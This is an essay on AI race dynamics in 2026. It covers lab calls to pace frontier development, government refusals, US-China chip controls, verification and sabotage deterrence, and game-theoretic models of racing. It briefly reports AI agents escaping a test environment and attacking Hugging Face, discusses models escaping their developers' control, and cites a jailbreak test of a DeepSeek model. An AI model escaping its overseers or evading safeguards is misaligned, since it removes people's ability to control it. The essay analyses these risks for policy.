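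Better training methods would weaken such a cap over time. Suppose the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 400 in five. Inspectors could probably find 11,000 chips, but 400 would fit in an ordinary office building. Monitoring chips is therefore much better suited to enforcing a delay of several years than a permanent ban, unless the cap keeps falling or also covers research into better methods.

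Monitoring chips also doesn't reveal whether they are being used for AI research, because AI systems can do that research on the same machines that serve customers. An inspector would have to know what the models are working on, and a company would hesitate to show that to a rival country. Nobody can recall models whose parameters are already public.

Amodei considers a complete global pause unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify, according to The Indian Express. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues working with the think tank IFP, proposes developing verification technology now so that countries that don't trust each other could make an agreement later. The group isn't sure that pacing, which means slowing frontier development without halting it so that safety work can keep up, would do more good than harm. In their version of pacing,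 governments would first define when automated AI research becomes dangerous. Past that point, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to wider use of existing AI.

### The laboratories ask for a brake

Events in 2026 directly tested whether AI developers would slow down. In January, Amodei still called the passage ahead "turbulent and inevitable", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents had escaped a test environment. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

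A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day.

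In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). The tools would be ready in case they became necessary. This was a smaller request than the slowdown some headlines reported. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

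The same month, the AI Futures Project published a much more ambitious plan, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* describes the central proposal as a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries would advance slowly and share everything except their models' parameters, so that outsiders could check their work. Rodriguez and Cox note that economic growth would roughly double every year even with the slowdown. According to Semafor, accelerationists rejected the plan's premise that superintelligence would otherwise destroy humanity.

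On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which went further than the July letter. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the essay within nine hours.

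Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. If that lead is six to nine months, it is too short to provide the year or two he hopes to gain. He proposes to lengthen it by restricting chips and preventing theft, and thinks a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate. But the takeover of the internet that he fears could come within a year, which may be too soon for a wider lead to help.

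### Washington and Beijing refuse

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, though he said some guardrails were possible, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He later called the warnings a hoax. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also reports, however, that his government had used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two advanced models for a couple of weeks in June. The government evidently can stop a company from offering a model, but in September it chose not to slow development.

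Beijing was hostile too. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, points out that Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. To Beijing, a slowdown on those terms could look like a way to make the American lead permanent. Its refusal is strong evidence that it would not accept those terms, but weaker evidence about whether it would accept equal limits on both sides.

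David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made a different objection. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, arguing that their companies set the pace at the frontier and didn't need anyone's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he warned that demanding new rules first would look like regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its own regulation and uses it against competitors. He later said that small companies, unlike large ones, could not absorb the cost of Amodei's rules.

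Sacks was partly right, because a company can delay its own model, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did. But he also assumed that the two companies could simply agree not to build superintelligence, although American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) notes that Amodei had asked the government to mediate for this reason. Sacks dismissed the request as an excuse to form a cartel. His position still conflicts with the claim that nobody can stop AI, since he told two companies that they could.

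Other politicians wanted much more than pacing. Common Dreams reported that in September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. The president can veto such a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws by the end of November.

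### Six weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay explaining Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model. The company had moved the start from November to January to improve the model's alignment and its security. He said no safety or security incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if progress was too slow. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

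Sceptics suspected that the company had missed its schedule and presented the delay as a virtue, which outsiders can't easily rule out. Releases hadn't visibly slowed. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other ten days after the September essay, and that Anthropic released two more in November. An Anthropic manager said the company had called for "pacing, not pausing".

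Amodei also asked Congress for a law that would require companies to assess the risks before each large training run and host embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous models. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already requires itself to wait 14 days, except for safety work.

During the wait, researchers would still have the old model's help, so they would lose only the extra speed from the new one. If research goes at pace *a* with the old model and *b* with the new one, a wait of *W* days delays research by roughly *W*(1 − *a*/*b*) days.

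| Pace with old model | Pace with new model | Time lost to a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 8 days |
| 2 | 4 | 45 days |
| 4 | 50 | 83 days |

The rule would therefore hardly delay small improvements, but it would cause a delay of almost the full 90 days after a jump like the one *AI 2027* describes. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction under control.

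The plan would still allow very fast progress. If each new model doubled the pace of research and another followed every 90 days, research would go about 16 times faster after a year. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, also objects in Common Dreams that nothing in the plan would stop a dramatic acceleration. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project fear that companies would carry on dangerously with official approval, because nobody knows how to judge reliably what a model might do. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

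Anthropic's lobbying is another reason for doubt. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says the only federal bill the company has supported would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He says he will believe Amodei's essay when Anthropic backs a bill that does what the essay describes.

The events of 2026 show only that companies can delay a training run by weeks and that a government can take a model off the market. Nobody has yet shown that rivals can slow down together for a year, and the two most important governments have refused to try.

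### Can believing in a race cause one?

If every developer thinks the others will build superintelligence regardless, each has a reason to hurry, and the prediction comes true. Whether this can happen depends on what each developer wants. Suppose two laboratories each choose whether to slow down or race, and the numbers represent how much one of them values each outcome.

| | The other slows | The other races |
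|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

In this example, a laboratory prefers a joint slowdown to anything else but would hate to slow down alone. If it thinks the other laboratory will slow down with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so slowing is better when *p* is above two thirds. Two laboratories with these preferences will therefore slow down if they trust each other enough and race if they don't.

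Now suppose racing while the other slows is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner expects to own the future. Each laboratory then does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 2 although they could have had 4. Trust alone no longer helps, and the laboratories need penalties for racing.

Beliefs can cause a race by lowering each side's trust in the others or by raising the prize it expects from winning. Embedded evaluators could raise trust by showing each company what the others are doing. Better evidence about how long a lead lasts could lower the expected prize, if it showed that leads are shorter than companies expect.

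Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic itself adds to the pressure. It competes at the frontier partly so that rivals will copy its safety practices, but its competition also pushes them to go faster.

The history of the atomic bomb shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can be enough to drive a race. Many of the scientists who built the bomb feared that Germany would build one first. Germany had given up any large-scale attempt in 1942, and by late 1944 Allied investigators had found documents showing that it had no bomb. The American project continued anyway, because by then it had its own momentum and other purposes. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left it on grounds of conscience.

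China's ambitions and the profits from AI are real, so belief doesn't explain everything. Vinge himself thought people could not prevent the change but could influence how it began, and he compared it to an avalanche set off by something small.

People who call AI unstoppable should say whether they would want to stop if every other developer did. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everybody. Someone who would still refuse is making a different objection, that stopping would be a mistake, and has to defend it on its merits.

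## Should a country build it first at home?

A government that can't persuade its rivals to slow down still has to decide whether to race. It could accept every other claim in the race argument and still expect racing to do it more harm than good, so the advice to build superintelligence first at home needs its own support.

### The case in its best form

The argument for building it first at home depends on the assumption that somebody will certainly build a machine that gives its owner enormous power. If so, people can influence only whose laws, courts and elections restrain that owner. Anyone who trusts their own country's institutions more than a rival's should then want the machine built at home, even if they would prefer that nobody built it.

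Aschenbrenner makes this case in *Situational Awareness*. He fears that no uprising could remove a dictator who had superintelligence, because robotic police and soldiers would never refuse an order. In *2028*, Anthropic argues similarly that authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and that AI could remove this limit.

Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In the first, the United States has stopped Chinese laboratories from smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China waits until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gain in 2028. In the second, the United States has not stopped these practices. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gets more out of them by using them sooner in its economy and armed forces. It also sells cheap models and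 data centres around the world.

The first scenario requires a much longer lead than the present six to nine months. Neither scenario includes an AI that escapes its developers' control, or an agreement between the two countries to slow down. Anthropic would also gain commercially if its Chinese competitors lost access to chips.

### Two contests that need different policies

"Winning the AI race" can refer to two contests. In one, countries compete to sell chips and models and to use them in factories, hospitals and armies. This contest has no finish line, and the country in second place still has a valuable industry. In the other, countries compete to build superintelligence, and that contest might end with one winner or with a machine that nobody controls.

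| Policy | Effect on the commercial contest | Effect on the contest for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Sell chips to the rival | Earns money and keeps customers on one's own hardware | Shortens the lead |
| Publish a model's parameters | Spreads one's own technology | Gives the rival the model |
| Delay a model for safety work | Loses sales | May prevent a catastrophe |

A common mistake is to use evidence about the first contest to justify racing in the second. A speaker makes this mistake by going from claims about market share or military drones to claims about permanent domination without an argument connecting them. A country can compete hard for customers and still seek an agreement that limits superintelligence.

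### What the United States has adopted

*Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, lists more than 90 federal actions, including removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and exporting complete packages of American chips and models to allies. It also encourages American companies to publish model parameters, which makes sense only in the commercial contest.

In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission. It directed the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI for research. The order compares the project's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its stated purpose is to speed up science rather than to build superintelligence.

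Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by May 2026 officials had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million H200s and similar AMD chips requested for companies with Chinese ties. The approved chips would fill almost nine data centres of 100,000 chips each, though some of the sales may never have gone through. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and that Washington never allowed sales of the generation in between.

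In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), tightened the rules again by extending the controls to companies that use American chips remotely through data centres in other countries. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will give a Chinese-owned company more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is roughly 760 H100 chips, at about 15,800 units each. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for buyers with American headquarters.

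Nvidia announced the same week that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but gave no reason. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the right chip restrictions were in place. Selling older chips while restricting remote use of newer ones is a compromise between the two contests.

### What "at home" has to cover

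An AI may be in a different country from the laboratory that developed it. The developer also needs chips, electricity and a safe place for the model's parameters, or weights. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan with Dutch machines, so building AI "at home" means building it within an alliance. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. If a company builds its data centres abroad because electricity is easier to get there, a foreign government has physical control of the computers.

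The weights are the easiest part to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could send it over a connection of one gigabit a second in a little over two hours. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, the transfer would take three months, which would give the owner time to notice. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

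Chinese companies also gain access to restricted chips. Anthropic cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people, who are accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asia, which the November rule is meant to prevent.

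In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how much a follower might learn from the leader even without theft. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's guesses that the follower is six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Both guesses can be true if the follower now gets most of its progress (81 per cent in Gan's model) from the leader's discoveries, because that help fades as the gap closes.

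Nobody has measured this share directly. If the estimate is even roughly right, racing at home also speeds up the rival, and the leader could pause for longer than its lead, whereas Amodei assumed that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead.

### A machine that nobody controls

The case for building at home depends on the owner being able to control the machine. If its developers lose control, their country makes no difference. A supporter can reply that some developers are more careful than others, so the choice of country affects the chance of losing control. Anthropic points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by last year. It also cites a government test in which a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 per cent of malicious requests that used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American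 models.

These figures are better evidence about misuse than about whether developers can control their models. A model that refuses to help criminals could still escape from its developers, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American laboratory.

Racing may also make the careful developer less careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice*, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

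Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a team, and seeing a rival do so is worth 1 − *e*. The "enmity" *e* is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as disaster. Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ:

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing less than *s* − Δ.
2. Winning that way is worth at most about *s* − Δ to the follower.
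3. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
4. The follower therefore accepts defeat as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still wins, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than that.

| Enmity (*e*) | Chance of disaster, lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster, lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

The model's units have no real-world meaning, but the pattern supports part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic concedes that a neck-and-neck race would discourage safety work, and it wants a longer lead partly for that reason. In the model, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 also doubles the lead needed for the same safety, which is a reason not to tell the public that second place would be a disaster.

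A longer lead could make the follower more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster, and those who were behind chose it more often. Armstrong and his co-authors treat a reckless loser as harmless because they assume that only the winner's AI is ever built, but in reality the follower's AI could escape too.

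Beating China also wouldn't end the race between American companies, which are closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories competing for a commercial prize. When they race, they go from automated programming to AI that outperforms human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions, so the useful result is the size of the difference between the two cases. Gan notes that the White House accord of September 2026 sets no penalties or limit on speed.

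### Would a rival let it happen?

A country that expects to lose the AI race for good has a reason to interfere first. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War", as Transformer reports. Two months later he, Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which warns that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation. They argue that a rival would feel threatened whether the project kept control of its AI or lost it, and so would disable the project before it finished. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

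*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to tampering with a model, and then to destroying data centres or chip factories. Its precedents include the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The best known of these, Stuxnet, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued the programme. Sabotage can clearly delay a project, but it is much less certain to stop one.

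This kind of deterrence also requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and disrupt it. Satellites can show a data centre, but not what its chips are computing. If one country began moving its computers underground, the other might strike while it still could. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also warns that deterrence by sabotage could become unstable.

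Supporters of racing can argue that China would hesitate to attack data centres in a country with nuclear weapons. This is a fair reply about bombing but a weaker one about cyberattacks, which are hard to trace. The threat of attack matters most if a country announces that it is seeking permanent dominance. A country that sells AI services and uses them in its economy gives its rivals much less reason to risk an attack.

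### Is China running the same race?

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and has since put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. According to Anthropic, the Chinese army uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company's goal was artificial superintelligence. So China is certainly competing in AI, and at least some of its companies want to build superintelligence.

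There is less evidence that the Chinese state is rushing towards superintelligence. Its main AI programme, AI+, aims to spread the use of AI across the economy and gives high priority to robots. Beijing has also restricted imports of the American H200 chip to encourage companies to use Chinese chips. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. If the government thought a few months could decide the future, it would probably have let them in.

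Both kinds of evidence can be read in other ways. Chinese executives say a shortage of computing power is their main constraint, so China may be concentrating on wider use of AI because it can't yet compete at the frontier. Beijing may also think its own chip industry will matter more over ten years than 600,000 foreign chips would now. A secret programme would leave few traces. Signs of a change of course would include China gathering most of its best chips under one project, or stopping its companies from publishing their best models. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models to themselves, though Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026.

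China's aims could also depend on what America does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that talk of a race may push China into one even if it isn't racing now.

### Who gains at home?

AI companies have used the fear of China to argue against restrictions on AI and for more military spending on it. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting uses of AI such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Transformer reports that Wang and Alex Karp of Palantir urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, while Scale received a $249 million defence contract and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

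A company's interest doesn't make its argument wrong, but it helps explain what the company leaves out. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, wants tighter controls on chips. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, lobbied to sell chips to China and argued that banning them would help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Anthropic and Huang each favored the policy that would help their own business. Advice that would cost the adviser money deserves more weight, and so do claims that an outsider can check.

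Ordinary citizens of the winning country could still lose out. Anthropic's argument that AI frees a dictator from depending on human enforcers also applies to elected leaders. Today, a president who wanted to stay in office illegally would need thousands of officials and soldiers to cooperate, and many would refuse. If he commanded a superintelligence, he might need very few of them. The same applies to company executives who controlled one.

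Defenders of the domestic-first argument can reply that democracies at least have courts, elections and a free press, and that their citizens can write rules before the machine exists. For example, a law could require approval from more than one branch of government before the armed forces used such a system, and could give inspectors a record of every order. But legislatures need time to pass such laws, and a race gives them less of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing promotes secrecy, which makes public debate harder. The case for a trusted country building the system first is therefore much stronger if that country has already limited the power of its own government and companies.

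### A two-country example

A small calculation shows when racing is the better choice. All its numbers are made up, and its structure comes from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND.

Two countries each decide whether to race or to pace their development. If there is no catastrophe, the country that finishes first gets 100 points and the other gets 40. If there is a catastrophe, both get 0. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first. If only one races, its chance is 90 per cent. The risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if both pace, and *q* if at least one races.

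If both pace, each can expect 0.95 × 70, or 66.5 points. If one country races alone, its chance of finishing first contributes 90 points and its chance of finishing second contributes 4, so it can expect 94 × (1 − *q*) points.

| Outcome for one country | *q* = 20% | *q* = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| It races, the rival paces | 75.2 | 56.4 |
| It paces, the rival races | 36.8 | 27.6 |
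| Both race | 56.0 | 42.0 |

At a risk of 20 per cent, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, although both countries would be better off if both paced, so this is again a prisoner's dilemma. At 40 per cent, a country does better by pacing if its rival paces. The change comes at a risk (*q*) of about 29 per cent, where 94 × (1 − *q*) equals 66.5.

In this example, racing is still the better response to a rival that races, because a second racer adds no danger. If one racer created a 40 per cent risk and two created a risk of more than 61 per cent, pacing would be better even against a rival that races.

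*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* finds the risk of catastrophe at which racing alone stops being worthwhile in a simpler game, where pausing means that nobody builds the machine. If catastrophe is *k* times as bad as winning is good, that risk is 1/(1 + *k*). It is 50 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good and 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad. Many people who call the race inescapable have not said what value of *k* they assume.

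Even when the risk is above 29 per cent, a country should pace only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. At a risk of 30 per cent it would need to be 96 per cent sure. At 40 per cent it would need to be 59 per cent sure, and at 60 per cent only 25 per cent sure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that racing reduces this confidence because it makes the rival more likely to race.

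**Verification.** Suppose inspectors have some chance of catching a secret race early enough for the other country to start racing too. Cheating then sometimes leads to an open race instead of an easy win, and pacing becomes less dangerous.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Risk above which pacing is the best reply to pacing | Trust needed at a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | 59% |
| 50% | 19% | 29% |
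| 90% | 8% | 6% |

Inspections can deter cheating without being perfect. With the different made-up payoffs in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But Gan also finds that inspection gets harder during a pause. If each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months, the time a secret programme needs to reach the point where the leader stopped falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. In Gan's example, the inspections needed after about 19 months would cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving their cost extends this to about 32 months. The AI Futures Project's plan includes a five-year pause, so it would need much cheaper inspections or a limit on new chips.

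So far the two governments have agreed to talk. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on superintelligence and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Within days, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down closer cooperation. In November the two presidents agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Bessent told CNBC in an interview described in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Three days earlier Washington had published its rule on remote access to chips. Beijing opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

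None of this lets either country check what the other is building. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the two countries start by telling each other where their large data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. Even this would help more with trust than with detection, since each side would still have to take the other's word about its models' abilities.

**The value of second place.** A country can also make racing less attractive without its rival's consent, by raising the value of finishing second. If second place were worth nothing, as people who expect the winner to own the future believe, racing would remain the best reply to a pacing rival up to a risk of 47 per cent. If it were worth 80 points, that threshold would fall to 13 per cent. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend policies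 that would raise the value of second place, though they don't put it in these terms. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whoever builds the most advanced AI first.
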